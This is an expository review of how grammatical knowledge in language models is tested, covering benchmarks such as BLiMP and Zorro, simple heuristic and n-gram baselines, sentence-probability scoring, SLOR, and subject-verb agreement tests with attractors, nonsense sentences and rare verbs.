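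*The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) reviews 337 studies of grammar in transformers, the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models. Twenty-five of the studies reported BLiMP scores, which averaged 72%. Scores were highest for agreement, with medians above 85% for every kind in BLiMP. Medians were below 75% where grammar depends heavily on meaning, as with polarity items, quantifiers and the verbs that can take an object. The same split appeared, less clearly, in more than 1,500 other accuracy scores covering 113 languages.

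The 72% average is a poor guide to current models' performance. It is lower than GPT-2's score in the original study because it includes many small models and some trained on very little text. Graichen and colleagues stopped collecting data in July 2025, and 58% of the results in their database come from BERT, a 2018 model, and its variants. The best transformer in the review matched or beat the human score in seven of eleven categories.

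Models that did well in one area of BLiMP also tended to do well in the others. Graichen and colleagues take this as a sign of a general syntactic ability. They may be right, but a model that has absorbed more word combinations, or that predicts text better for any other reason, would also improve in every area. We can't tell from the correlation which explanation is correct.

### Rules that ignore sentence structure

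In 2022 Alex Warstadt and Samuel Bowman argued that a model's successes are more informative than its failures. If a model with no advantage over a child passes a test that requires grammar, then grammar can be learned without advantages that children lack, whereas a failure could have many causes. Vázquez Martínez, Heuser and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition*, replied that this argument works only if the test requires grammar, and they tested how much of two benchmarks they could solve without it.

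One was BLiMP, and the other was Zorro, a simpler benchmark that uses only words young children hear and has 2,000 pairs for each of its 23 templates. Philip Huebner and colleagues had published Zorro in 2021 along with BabyBERTa, a small transformer trained on about five million words of speech to children.

For each template, Vázquez Martínez and colleagues wrote a rule that picks a sentence by its spelling, word positions or length, without referring to phrases or subjects. On one Zorro template, the rule chooses the sentence whose third-last word is "the", and on another, the sentence that contains "more" or "fewer". On BLiMP, the rule chooses the sentence without "ever" for several polarity templates and the shorter sentence for one pronoun template. These four rules score 100% on those templates. Averaged over all templates, the rules scored 93.97% on Zorro and 84.35% on BLiMP, and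 the BLiMP average is higher than GPT-2's.

On Zorro, the rules scored at least 96% on every template for subject-verb agreement, but on BLiMP they did worst in that area. One of the BLiMP rules chooses the sentence with an odd number of words ending in "s". This can work because English usually puts an "s" on either the noun or the verb, so "The dog barks" and "The dogs bark" each have one, while "*The dog bark" has none and "*The dogs barks" has two. But irregular nouns and other words like "has" can throw the count off, and the rules for BLiMP's six agreement templates scored only between about 50% and 74%. Vázquez Martínez and colleagues point out that a different shortcut, making the last verb agree with the first noun, would work on all six because the subject always comes first. However, using this shortcut requires identifying the nouns and verbs, and they did not score it.

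They also trained two five-gram models on the same child-directed speech as BabyBERTa. One counted sequences of words and the other sequences of parts of speech, such as "article, noun, verb".

| Average accuracy (%) | Zorro | BLiMP |
|---|---|---|
| BabyBERTa | 78.91 | 60.72 |
| Five-gram model, words | 63.44 | 50.72 |
| Five-gram model, parts of speech | 57.59 | 37.93 |
| Hand-written rules | 93.97 | 84.35 |

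BabyBERTa scores higher on average than the five-gram models, but at least one of them beat it on 11 of Zorro's 23 templates and 23 of BLiMP's 67. So on nearly half of Zorro's templates, a good score from BabyBERTa gives no reason to think it has learned more than short sequences.

Vázquez Martínez and colleagues also report that at least one of the two five-gram models was right 83.43% of the time on Zorro and 68.32% on BLiMP. They read these high figures as another sign that surface patterns can solve the tests. This part of the argument is weak, because two people flipping coins would score 75% on the same measure. If the two models' errors were unrelated, their separate averages would imply scores of about 85% on Zorro and 69% on BLiMP, slightly higher than those reported.

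Some BLiMP items don't test a rule of grammar. The benchmark counts "That dancer wouldn't aggravate herself" as correct and "That dancer wouldn't aggravate himself" as an error, though both are grammatical. To get "Sherry can't forget herself" right, a model needs the information that Sherry is usually a woman's name, which is a fact about names. A model can therefore gain or lose points on these items regardless of its grammatical ability.

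As an alternative, Vázquez Martínez and colleagues recommend the LI-Adger dataset, which consists of sentences from the journal *Linguistic Inquiry* and from David Adger's textbook *Core Syntax*. It has eight examples of each of 519 sentence types, all written by hand to be plausible and rated by many people. The researchers arranged the sentences into 2,391 minimal pairs. People got 95.7% right, and every model did clearly worse. A trigram model did about as well as BabyBERTa once its scores were adjusted for sentence length and word frequency.

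That trigram model was trained on 100 million words, about twenty times as many as BabyBERTa, so the comparison favors it. Still, the comparison shows that better test sentences alone don't prevent simple models from scoring well.

Unlike ordinary accuracy, the dataset's eight examples of each type can also be used to check consistency. They share a structure, so someone who judges by structure should rate them all about the same. People's ratings within a type varied by 0.288 standard deviations on average, and those of the neural models by 0.451 to 0.554, which seems to suggest that the models were reacting to particular words. However, consistency isn't a reliable sign of structure either, at least measured this way, because the trigram model, which has no access to structure, came closest to people at 0.331 when scored by plain probability and was the furthest away at 0.599 with the adjustment.

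### How low the baselines really are

BabyLM is a yearly competition to train the best model on no more than 10 million or 100 million words. The best entries score 81% on BLiMP with the smaller limit and 86% with the larger, according to Bazin and colleagues. Păpușoi and Nisioi (2025), in *A Comparison of Elementary Baselines for BabyLM*, tried much simpler methods on the same data. Their n-gram models scored between 59% and 63%. A method that adds up how common the words in each sentence are, regardless of order, scored 66.3%.

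This suspicious result came from a flaw in the competition's scoring program, which counted ties as correct. In 22 of BLiMP's 67 sets, the two sentences of a pair contain exactly the same words in a different order. The word-frequency method gives both sentences the same score, so it got full marks on those sets. On the other 45 it scored 49.8%, no better than chance. Păpușoi and Nisioi then built a dummy model that always produces a tie, and it scored 100%.

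Ties may have lowered a score in the study by Vázquez Martínez and colleagues. Their parts-of-speech model got 1.95%, far below chance, on Zorro's choice between "himself" and "herself". The two words are the same part of speech, so the model probably gave both sentences the same probability and was marked wrong for the tie. It helps to check how a study scored ties before quoting its baseline.

With the flaw removed, word frequency explains none of the success on BLiMP, and n-grams explain only a little. Păpușoi and Nisioi's version of GPT-BERT, the transformer that won the 2024 competition, scored about 80%. Popa, Feroiu and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap in Romanian with *BLiMP-RO*, a hand-written benchmark on which people score 96%. After training on the same 10 million words of video captions, a trigram model scored 61% and GPT-BERT scored 77%. Small transformers clearly learn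 more from a text than the frequencies of its short word sequences.

The hand-written rules are harder to dismiss because they beat most of these models, but the people who wrote them knew the templates and which sentence in each pair was right. When a thousand pairs share a design, some visible feature nearly always distinguishes the good sentences from the bad ones, and a person who looks for it will find it. A high score for the rules is therefore evidence about the test. Vázquez Martínez and colleagues accept this and say they don't claim that any model uses such rules.

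A model would also have difficulty using these rules, because they contradict each other. The rule for one pronoun template is to choose the shorter sentence, and for another it is to choose the longer one. For the waiters, the rule is to avoid "what" if the object is present and to choose "what" if it is missing. The rule-writers could switch between rules because they knew which template they were dealing with, but a model isn't given that information. It would need dozens of rules and a way to recognise when each applies, which is hardly a simple alternative to grammar.

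Separate scores for each template can reveal a model's fixed preference. BabyBERTa scored 91% and 92% on the two BLiMP templates where the sentence with "that" is correct, and 29% and 15% on the two where it is wrong. These scores suggest that the model favors "that" whether or not it is correct, a pattern hidden by the 57% average, which looks like mild competence.

### What one more correct answer is worth

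The choice of test sentences determines what a score can mean. For example, a model might choose between "is" and "are" by matching the verb to the nearest noun before it, the first noun in the sentence, or the subject. The table shows which verb each of these three hypotheses predicts.

| Sentence | Nearest noun | First noun | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| The keys ... rusty | are | are | are |
| The keys to the cabinet ... rusty | is | are | are |
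| Behind the cabinet the keys ... rusty | are | is | are |
| Behind the cabinet the keys to the drawer ... rusty | is | is | are |

A model that chooses "are" in "The keys are rusty" could be matching the verb to the subject, the nearest noun or the first noun. Choosing "are" in "The keys to the cabinet are rusty" is evidence against only the nearest-noun pattern, and choosing it in "Behind the cabinet the keys are rusty" is evidence against only the first-noun pattern. The sentence with the drawer is the only one where the correct verb agrees with the subject but not with the first noun or the nearest noun.

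Even all four together don't rule out every simple pattern, because the correct verb is always "are" and a model that always predicts "are" gets full marks. The test also needs reversed versions, such as "Behind the cabinets the key to the drawers is rusty".

The likelihood ratio puts a number on this. It compares how probable a result is under two hypotheses:

likelihood ratio = P(result | hypothesis A) / P(result | hypothesis B)

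A ratio of 1 means that the result favours neither pattern. Suppose that a model following any of the three patterns departs from it 2% of the time. In "The keys are rusty", the probability that the model chooses "are" is 0.98 whether it follows the subject or the first noun, so the ratio is 0.98/0.98 = 1. In the sentence with the drawer, the probability of "are" is 0.98 if the model follows the subject and 0.02 if it follows the first noun, so choosing "are" favours the subject by 0.98/0.02, or 49 to 1.

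If the slips are independent, the ratios for separate sentences multiply. Two correct answers on sentences like the one with the drawer give 49 × 49, or about 2,400 to 1. A thousand correct answers on sentences like "The keys are rusty" still give only 1 to 1, because the ratio for each sentence is 1.

In practice the ratio might not be exactly 1, because one pattern could be slightly more error-prone than the other. Say that a model which follows the subject slips 2% of the time and one which follows the first noun slips 3% of the time. If the model gets 980 out of 1,000 easy sentences right, the ratio is

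(0.98/0.97)⁹⁸⁰ × (0.02/0.03)²⁰ ≈ 7

Together, the thousand sentences favour the subject by 7 to 1, much less strongly than the single sentence about the drawer does. Even that ratio depends entirely on a guess about slips.

Even with a good template, more items add little after the first few. Five correct answers on sentences built like the one with the drawer favour the explanation that the model follows the subject, rather than the first noun, by more than 280 million to 1, so the other 995 items are unnecessary for that comparison. A model that follows the second noun would also get all thousand right, because "keys" is always the second noun in those sentences. It would fail on "The keys to the cabinet are rusty", where the second noun is "cabinet" and it would predict "is".

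Warstadt and colleagues chose 1,000 pairs per template to limit random noise, which is a sensible number for that purpose. If a model gets 90% right, a sample of 1,000 measures its accuracy to within about two percentage points, while a sample of 20 could easily be off by more than ten. But a precise measure of how often the model is right on one template doesn't explain why it is right.

In BLiMP's 6,000 agreement pairs, the subject is always the first noun. Agreeing with the subject and agreeing with the first noun therefore give the same answers, so GPT-2's score of 89% is not evidence for one rule over the other. It is evidence against a rule of agreeing with the nearest noun, because 2,000 of the pairs have another noun between the subject and the verb, and GPT-2 still beat chance when that noun differed in number from the subject. Jumelet and colleagues used real sentences, which are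 more varied. But they balanced their pairs for nouns between the subject and the verb, not for nouns before the subject, so the number of sentences like the ones that begin "Behind the cabinet" is left to chance.

Researchers can apply the same reasoning to a finished benchmark by removing the items that a simple model gets right. Güven and colleagues did this with their polarity pairs. The multilingual models averaged 94.5% on pairs that a five-gram model ranked correctly and 87.7% on pairs it ranked incorrectly. The gap was 13.1 points for the smallest model, Gemma 3 1B, and 2.8 points for Gemma 3 27B. The 27B model's 96.1% on the harder pairs is better evidence than its overall score of 97.9%, because counts of short word sequences would have led it to the wrong answer on those pairs. But the filter removes only the pairs that this five-gram model could solve, so it would not rule out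 a shortcut that skips over words, such as following the first noun.

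## What sentence probability can and cannot reveal about grammaticality

To get a pair right on BLiMP, a model only has to rank the grammatical sentence above the ungrammatical one. Evelina Leivada, Vittoria Dentella and Fritz Günther objected to this kind of test in 2024 because people can judge a sentence without comparing it to another. They argued that if a model's probabilities reflected grammar, grammatical sentences would fall above some threshold and ungrammatical ones below it, but that no such threshold exists. In response, Hu and colleagues agree that probability separates the two groups badly, but argue that it would do so even for a model that had learned the grammar.

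### Why a threshold fails

Lau, Clark and Lappin (2016), in *Grammaticality, Acceptability, and Probability*, point out that the probabilities of all possible sentences add up to 1. At most 100 sentences can therefore have a probability of 0.01 or more, and in general at most 1/ε sentences can have a probability of ε or more. English has infinitely many grammatical sentences, because it has no longest sentence, so any threshold above zero excludes all but a finite number of them.

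In the invented example near the start, "*The keys to the cabinet is rusty" had a surprisal of 37 bits, which is a probability of 1 in 2³⁷. No more than 2³⁷ strings, about 137 billion, can be at least that probable. With ten sensible choices for each word, there are 10²⁰ twenty-word sentences, so fewer than one in 700 million of them could be as probable as the ungrammatical one. A model could avoid this only by giving every ungrammatical string a probability of zero, which would make it a bad model of real text, since real text contains plenty of errors.

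This rules out a single threshold for sentences of every length, and Chomsky predicted in 1957 that a threshold would also fail among sentences of equal length. He wrote that if we ranked sequences of a given length by how closely they approximate English statistically, grammatical and ungrammatical ones would be scattered throughout the list. Hu and colleagues derive the same prediction from an account of how sentences come to be written.

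### Messages and errors

In this account, a writer has a message in mind and puts it into words, either correctly or with a grammatical error. The probability of a string s adds up all the ways in which it could have come about:

P(s) = Σₘ Σ₉ P(m) × P(g | m) × P(s | m, g)

Here m is a message, and g is 1 if the writer expresses it without error and 0 otherwise. P(m) is the probability that someone wants to express m, P(g | m) is the probability of g given that message, and P(s | m, g) is the probability that the writer then produces the string s.

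Hu and colleagues assume that each message has exactly one error-free string. To make this true, they treat the choice of wording as part of the message, so "Sam gave presents to the children" and "Sam gave the children presents" express different messages. A string is grammatical if it is the error-free expression of some message, and ungrammatical otherwise. All of an ungrammatical string's probability therefore comes from writers who made a mistake.

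They also assume that mistakes are rare, that they leave the string close to what the writer intended, and that they are about equally likely whatever the message. If ε is the probability of a mistake and there are K different mistakes to make at each step, a particular string that lies d mistakes away from the intended one has a probability of roughly (ε/K)ᵈ. Two mistakes are much rarer than one. With some further conditions, which mainly exclude strings that could easily be slips for something far more common, nearly every term in the sum becomes small enough to ignore. For a grammatical sentence s that expresses m, and an ungrammatical s′ one mistake away from it, what remains is

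P(s) ≈ P(m)

P(s′) ≈ (ε/K) × P(m)

Dividing the probability of one sentence in a minimal pair by that of the other cancels P(m), the probability of the message they share. Suppose writers make a mistake in 2% of sentences, and there are ten equally likely mistakes. The grammatical sentence is then about 10/0.02 = 500 times as probable as the ungrammatical one, however common the message is. This is the formal case for minimal pairs. If two sentences are unrelated, the probabilities of their messages don't cancel. An ungrammatical sentence whose message is a million times as common as the grammatical sentence's will be about 2,000 times as probable despite the error.

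The assumption that mistakes are equally likely across messages is not quite true. Hu and colleagues note that a message that needs clauses nested inside clauses probably produces more errors. But the argument only requires error rates to vary much less than message probabilities do, which seems safe because some messages are many millions of times as common as others.

### One moon and several

Hu and colleagues illustrate the account with eight strings, made by choosing "the" or "a", then "moon" or "moons", then "emerge" or "emerges". Three are grammatical: "The moon emerges", "A moon emerges" and "The moons emerge". GPT-2 assigns "The moons emerge" a lower probability than the ungrammatical "The moon emerge".

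Some invented numbers show how this can happen without any ignorance of grammar. Let 90% of messages be about the moon, 9.5% about a moon and 0.5% about several moons. The writer knows English perfectly but makes each possible one-word slip 1% of the time. "*The moon emerge" comes about mainly through a wrong verb in "The moon emerges", and occasionally through a wrong noun in "The moons emerge":

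0.9 × 0.01 + 0.005 × 0.01 ≈ 0.009

"The moons emerge" comes almost entirely from writers who mean several moons and make no slip:

0.005 × 0.97 ≈ 0.005

The ungrammatical string is nearly twice as common as the grammatical one, so GPT-2's preference for it is not evidence that the model lacks the agreement rule. The fair comparison is between "The moon emerges" and "*The moon emerge", and in this example the first is almost a hundred times as probable as the second.

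Hu and colleagues raise the puzzle of why language models' probabilities for grammatical and ungrammatical sentences overlap so much when the models nearly always produce grammatical text. The example also helps explain this, because a common error can be more probable than a rare correct sentence even when errors as a whole are rare. The imaginary writer produces a grammatical string about 98% of the time but still writes "*The moon emerge" more often than "The moons emerge".

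Hu and colleagues count seven minimal pairs among the eight strings, including "The moons emerge" and "*The moon emerge", which differ by only one word. Yet they also require that the ungrammatical string very probably be a failed attempt at the same message. "*The moon emerge" is more likely to be a failed attempt at "The moon emerges", so by that requirement the pair should not count. The stricter reading is more useful for writing test sentences, because changing the verb usually preserves the message, while changing the noun may replace it with a more common one. The same problem arises with "Cordelia went to the store herself" and "*He went to the store herself", where a model may assign the error a higher probability because "he" is much more common than "Cordelia".

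Badly matched sentence pairs can make a model look worse than it is. Hu and colleagues cite the study by Vázquez Martínez and colleagues as one at risk of this problem. That study used pairs of linguists' examples, and the pairing may explain part of the gap between models and people.

### Testing the account

The equation describes text that people write. It applies to a language model to the extent that the model has learned the probabilities of strings in that text. Hu and colleagues drew three predictions from the equation and tested them on about 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese. They used GPT-2 and Llama 3 70B for English, and Chinese versions of GPT-2 and Llama 3 8B for Chinese.

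In the message-and-error account, the probabilities of both sentences in a pair depend on how probable their message is, so a pair about something ordinary should contain two fairly probable sentences and a pair about something odd two improbable ones. If probability depended on grammar alone, all ungrammatical sentences would have about the same tiny probability. Hu and colleagues found a strong correlation between the probabilities of the paired sentences in both languages. They then measured how similar the two sentences in each pair were in meaning, using a separate model that turns sentences into lists of numbers. As they had predicted, the correlation was generally weaker when the meanings were less similar.

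This correlation is weaker support than it may seem, because the sentences in a minimal pair share nearly all their words as well as their message. A bigram model would multiply almost the same probabilities for both sentences and produce a similar correlation, even though it doesn't represent messages at all.

Human ratings provide a harder test. If the message contributes equally to both sentences' probabilities, subtracting one log probability from the other should leave only the effect of the error. A larger gap in probability should then go with a larger gap in how acceptable people find the two sentences. Hu and colleagues used 1,883 English pairs based on examples in *Linguistic Inquiry* and 213 Chinese pairs from a syntax textbook. Native speakers had rated each sentence separately on a seven-point scale. The researchers discarded the quarter of the pairs whose wording differed most,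 because some matched sentences with little in common, such as a sentence about falling apples and "*The submarine emerged an abrupt emergence".

The gaps in probability and in ratings were correlated in both languages. In English the correlation fell as the two sentences in a pair grew less alike in meaning, which fits the account. In Chinese it showed no clear decline. Hu and colleagues suggest that the Chinese pairs varied less in similarity, that Chinese speakers' ratings may reflect somewhat different factors, or that the program measured similarity less well in Chinese. There were also too few Chinese pairs to show a trend reliably, with about 160 left after a quarter were discarded, or about 16 in each of the ten similarity groups. The Chinese result therefore doesn't confirm the account, but it isn't strong evidence against it.

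To test the remaining prediction, which concerns the threshold, Hu and colleagues pooled the grammatical and ungrammatical sentences from five English datasets and measured how well different scores separated them. They used the AUC, the area under a curve that plots correct detections against false alarms as the threshold moves. The AUC equals the probability that a randomly chosen grammatical sentence scores higher than a randomly chosen ungrammatical one. It is 0.5 for a useless score and 1 for a score with a perfect threshold.

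Two pairs are enough to show how a model can rank every pair correctly and still have a poor AUC:

| | Grammatical sentence (bits) | Ungrammatical sentence (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Pair about keys | 36 | 37 |
| Pair about yaks | 50 | 51 |

Lower surprisal means higher probability, so this invented model gets both pairs right. There are four ways to compare a grammatical sentence with an ungrammatical one. The grammatical sentence is more probable in three of them, but the grammatical yak sentence is less probable than the ungrammatical keys sentence, so the AUC is 0.75. With a hundred pairs spread out in the same way, accuracy within pairs would still be 100%, but the AUC would be 0.505, barely better than guessing.

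In the real test, the AUC never exceeded 0.75 for either model with any of the five ways of scoring a sentence. On standard minimal pairs, the same models chose the grammatical sentence about 80% of the time. These figures are closer than they look, because both measure how often a grammatical sentence scores higher than an ungrammatical one, though the AUC compares any two such sentences and minimal pairs compare matched ones. The 0.75 comes from the most favourable scores, which correct for sentence length.

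The threshold objection therefore fails as an argument that models don't know grammar, since a speaker who knows the grammar perfectly but occasionally slips would fail the same test. It still identifies a real difference, because people can judge whether a single sentence is correct, but a sentence's probability alone doesn't show whether it is. Hu and colleagues answer that a test should suit its subject, and that nobody should judge a squirrel's intelligence by its ability to solve a Rubik's cube. This answer is reasonable when applied to what a model has learned, but less reasonable as a defense of the claim that models judge sentences as people do. A model's internal activations might also contain information about grammaticality that its probabilities obscure. Researchers look for this information with probes, which are simple classifiers trained on those activations.

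Surrounding text can also affect people's judgements. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026) mentions a 2020 study in which placing sentences in a text narrowed the range of people's ratings.

### Correcting for length and rare words

If length and word choice get in the way, one can try to subtract them. Lau and colleagues give the example of "I saw a cat" and "I saw a yak", which are about equally acceptable, although "yak" makes the second far less probable. Among the corrections they tried was the syntactic log-odds ratio, or SLOR, which Pauls and Klein (2012), in *Large-Scale Syntactic Language Modeling with Treelets*, had proposed for a different task:

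SLOR(s) = (log P(s) − log Pᵤ(s)) / |s|

P(s) is the probability of the string, and |s| is its length in words or tokens. Pᵤ(s) is the product of the words' overall frequencies, which is what the string's probability would be if word order and context made no difference. The table shows both probabilities as surprisals, and its numbers are again invented.

| Sentence | Model's surprisal (bits) | Surprisal from word frequency alone (bits) | SLOR |
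|---|---|---|---|
| I saw a cat | 21 | 36 | (36 − 21)/4 = 3.75 |
| I saw a yak | 28 | 43 | (43 − 28)/4 = 3.75 |
| *I saw cat a | 27 | 36 | (36 − 27)/4 = 2.25 |

The ungrammatical sentence has a higher raw probability than the one about the yak. SLOR gives the two grammatical sentences equal scores and the ungrammatical one a lower score, so a threshold of 3 would separate these three correctly. Hu and colleagues show that SLOR measures how much, on average, the preceding words raise the probability of the next one. A SLOR of 3.75 bits means that context makes a typical word about 13 times as probable as its frequency alone would. Because the score is an average, it doesn't fall as sentences get longer, and an unlimited number of sentences can score above a threshold.

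Lau and colleagues tested such scores against people's ratings. They used 2,500 sentences based on the British National Corpus, a large collection of British English, and introduced errors through machine translation into another language and back. They also used 133 example sentences from Adger's textbook, after removing those that were odd in meaning. The table shows how well the scores of two of their models, both trained on the British National Corpus, correlated with the average rating. A correlation of 1 would be a perfect match, and 0 would mean no relation.

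| | Raw log probability | SLOR |
|---|---|---|
| Translated sentences, trigram model | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| Translated sentences, recurrent network | 0.32 | 0.53 |
| Textbook sentences, trigram model | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| Textbook sentences, recurrent network | 0.32 | 0.23 |

On the translated sentences, the correction helped the network a lot. One person's ratings correlated with everyone else's at about 0.67, so 0.53 is respectable. On the textbook sentences, the same correction made the network worse, and it scored below a model that uses only the two preceding words. The exact figures are uncertain with 133 sentences, but they don't suggest that the more powerful model matched people's ratings more closely. Machine translation produces clumsy word sequences that many models can detect, whereas linguists choose their examples to isolate particular rules.

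SLOR subtracts the full rarity of every word from every model's score, and this turns out to be too much. Tjuatja, Neubig and colleagues (2025), in *What Goes Into a LM Acceptability Judgment?*, replaced it with a formula that has two adjustable numbers:

score(s) = (log P(s) − β log Pᵤ(s) + γ) / |s|

Setting β = 1 and γ = 0 in the formula gives SLOR. Tjuatja and colleagues instead estimated β and γ separately for each model from people's ratings of 1,450 sentences from *Linguistic Inquiry*, and checked the results on held-out ratings. They tested Pythia and OPT models with 14 million to 30 billion parameters. The best β was below 1 for every Pythia model and tended to be lower for the larger ones. The best γ was always positive, so dividing by length had scored long sentences too high.

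Larger models are better at predicting rare words from context, which explains β. After "The Tibetan herder milked her", a good model already gives "yak" a high probability, so the word barely lowers the sentence's probability. SLOR still compensates for the word's rarity, which inflates the sentence's score. For the two largest Pythia models, the new formula raised the correlation with human ratings by 0.17 over SLOR. That closed 46% of the gap between SLOR's correlation and the 0.86 correlation between two halves of the human raters.

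Hu and colleagues did not include this formula among their five scores, so 0.75 may not be the best separation their models could achieve. The formula does use human ratings, which the model was not trained on. But two numbers that adjust for length and frequency can't add much information about grammar, so most of the improvement must come from information already in the model's probabilities.

### A preference without a rule

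The message-and-error account explains why comparing matched sentences is sound, but not how a model arrives at its preference. Chomsky's "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" shows how little a model may need to form one. The sentence and its reversal contain the same five words, so neither length nor word frequency can explain a preference between them. In his 2000 reply, Pereira points out that Turing and Good had worked out a way to reserve some probability for unseen events, published by 1953, four years before *Syntactic Structures*.

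Pereira's own model estimates the probability of a word y after a word x by way of hidden classes:

P(y | x) = Σ_c P(c | x) × P(y | c)

Each word makes some classes likely, and each class makes some next words likely. Even if "green ideas" never appears in the training data, the model can learn from pairs such as "new ideas" and "green cars" that words like "green" often precede words like "ideas". It also has far fewer numbers to learn. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, a full table of word pairs has 2.5 billion entries, while a model with sixteen classes needs about 1.6 million. A model with classes like these, and no representation of phrases, gave Chomsky's sentence a far higher probability than its reversal.

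Simple patterns can also predict human ratings well. *Do We Need Neural Models to Explain Human Judgments of Acceptability?* (2019) reports that its best and simplest model of the ratings needed only the frequency of four- or five-word sequences, the frequency of single words and the number of misspellings. The model's predictions matched the average rating more closely than the raters matched one another. A high correlation with human ratings therefore doesn't prove that a model knows a structural rule. However, sentences with spelling mistakes are not much like linguists' test cases, so this result doesn't show that short sequences would predict judgements about agreement across a long phrase.

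Better matching would not remove this limit. "The keys to the cabinet are rusty" and "*The keys to the cabinet is rusty" meet every condition that Hu and colleagues set. The two sentences have the same message, the bad one contains one error, and the most likely explanation for it is a slip in writing the good one. A model that makes every verb agree with the first noun would still prefer the right sentence. Matching controls for what the sentences are about, but it does not rule out this shortcut, which picks the right verb using the first noun that both sentences share.

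## Test sentences in which the rule and a simpler pattern disagree

To separate a rule from a shortcut, researchers need sentences on which the two give different answers. In "The keys to the cabinet are rusty", the rule requires "are" to agree with "keys", but a model that matches the verb to the nearest noun would choose "is" because of the attractor "cabinet". Researchers can also test the rule against word frequency by choosing verbs whose correct form is much rarer than the incorrect one. Ordinary text contains few sentences of this kind, so experimenters have to search for them or build them, and several disputes about the results concern how well they did so.

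### Attractors

Linzen and colleagues trained a small recurrent network on a tenth of about 1.35 million Wikipedia sentences to predict, from the words before a verb, whether the verb would be singular or plural. They gave it the correct answer for each training example. On new sentences, it made errors 0.83% of the time, compared with 4.2% for a second network that saw only the nouns. When the last noun before the verb was an attractor, meaning that it differed in number from the subject, the first network's error rate rose to about 6% and the nouns-only network's to 46%. A model that always matched the verb to the nearest noun would have got all of these sentences wrong.

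Another network, trained only to predict the next word, did much worse, with errors on 6.78% of sentences overall and about a third of those with a single attractor. Google's best language model of the time, which had a billion parameters, still failed on 28.5% of the single-attractor sentences. On sentences with four attractors, it did worse than always choosing the singular would. Linzen and colleagues concluded that text prediction alone is not enough to learn agreement.

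That conclusion lasted two years. In *Colorless green recurrent networks dream hierarchically*, Gulordava, Bojanowski and colleagues (2018) trained a larger and more carefully tuned recurrent network only on text prediction, and it beat the 2016 language models on the same test. Marvin and Linzen's own network was right on 57% of their sentences with a prepositional phrase before the verb. Newman, Ang and colleagues (2021) report in *Refining Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models* that the largest version of GPT-2 was right on 96% of them. The largest models in Jumelet and colleagues' 2025 benchmark did at least as well on real English sentences. Large models no longer make errors at the 2016 rates, so plain attractor sentences are now too easy for us to learn much from them about a large model.

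### Grammatical nonsense

Even when a sentence contains an attractor, a model may be able to use word meanings to choose the verb. In "dogs in the neighbourhood often bark", it could choose "bark" because dogs bark and neighbourhoods don't. To prevent this, Gulordava and colleagues used a program to replace every noun, verb and adjective in a real sentence with a random word of the same grammatical form. "It presents the case for marriage equality and states" became "It stays the shuttle for honesty insurance and finds", and the model was correct if it gave "finds" a higher probability than "find". The table shows the percentage of correct choices in four languages.

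| | Italian | English | Hebrew | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five-gram model, real sentences | 63.9 | 63.4 | 72.1 | 73.5 |
| Five-gram model, nonsense | 52.8 | 43.4 | 61.7 | 56.8 |
| Recurrent network, real sentences | 92.1 | 81.0 | 94.7 | 96.1 |
| Recurrent network, nonsense | 85.5 | 74.1 | 80.8 | 88.8 |

Italian speakers who chose between the same verb forms did not do much better than the network. English was the hardest language, but its test set came from only 41 real sentences, and some had two defensible answers, such as "if you have any questions or need/needs".

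The drop from real sentences to nonsense suggests that the network relied on familiar words to some extent, but most of its success remained without them. This is good evidence against stored word pairs but weaker evidence for a structural rule, because replacing the words does not change their order. In the sentence about the shuttle, the noun nearest to "finds" is "insurance", which is singular, so the nearest-noun pattern also gives the right answer. *Linguistic generalization and compositionality in modern artificial neural networks* (2019) notes that other researchers suspected a different shortcut, giving every verb the number of the first noun.

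Karim Lasri, Alessandro Lenci and Thierry Poibeau combined the two designs in *Does BERT Really Agree?* (2022), testing BERT on nonsense sentences with and without attractors. BERT did well on simple nonsense sentences but failed to generalise when they contained even one attractor. A model can evidently handle nonsense and attractors separately but fail when a sentence has both.

### Rare verbs

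Most agreement tests use a handful of common verbs. Newman and colleagues tested GPT-2 on 1,265 of them and scored the results in two ways. One score is simply the share of verbs for which the correct form is more probable. The other asks how often the model would produce a correct form if it wrote the next word itself:

weighted score = Σ P(correct form) / Σ [P(correct form) + P(incorrect form)]

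Suppose that after "The keys to the cabinet" a model gives "are" a probability of 0.50, "is" 0.10, "exist" 0.01 and "exists" 0.03. It gets "be" right and "exist" wrong, so the first score is 50%. The weighted score is 0.51/0.64, or 80%, because the model gives little probability to either form of "exist".

On the sentences with a prepositional phrase, GPT-2's score fell from 96% to 76% when all the verbs counted equally, and its weighted score was 84%. Across the models tested, scores were up to 40% lower on verbs to which a model gave a low probability. Some apparent errors on the simplest sentences may not be errors. "The officer" can begin "The officer experience is overwhelming", in which "experience" is a noun, and the first two words don't show whether a noun or a verb comes next. This problem doesn't arise when a phrase separates the subject and verb, so it can't explain the fall to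 76%.

A model could have learned a general rule and still score lower on unlikely verbs, according to *Frequency Effects on Syntactic Rule Learning in Transformers* (2021), by Jason Wei, Dan Garrette, Tal Linzen and Ellie Pavlick. They trained many copies of BERT from scratch and controlled how often particular verb forms appeared in the training text. The copies often chose the correct form for subjects and verbs that had never occurred together, which a table of stored pairs could not do. But the choice also depended on how common the verb form was, both overall and relative to the other form of the same verb. Wei and colleagues concluded that BERT behaves like a system that has the rule but sometimes makes errors because it strongly favors the more common form or hasn't learned whether a rare word is singular or plural.

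This example uses invented numbers to show how a rule and a frequency preference can combine. Suppose a model's rule makes the verb form that matches the subject 20 times as likely as it would otherwise be. One verb's singular and plural forms are equally common, while another verb's singular form is 50 times as common as its plural.

| | Odds of the plural form after a plural subject | Odds of the plural form after a singular subject |
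|---|---|---|
| Both forms equally common | 20 to 1 | 1 to 20 |
| Singular form 50 times as common | 1 to 2.5 | 1 to 1,000 |

On the second verb, the model always chooses the singular, so it scores 50%, the same as a model with no rule that picks the more common form. But making the subject plural multiplies the odds of the plural verb by 400 in both rows, whereas without a rule the odds would not change. Accuracy doesn't capture this difference, but researchers can measure it by changing only the subject's number and comparing the verb probabilities before and after.

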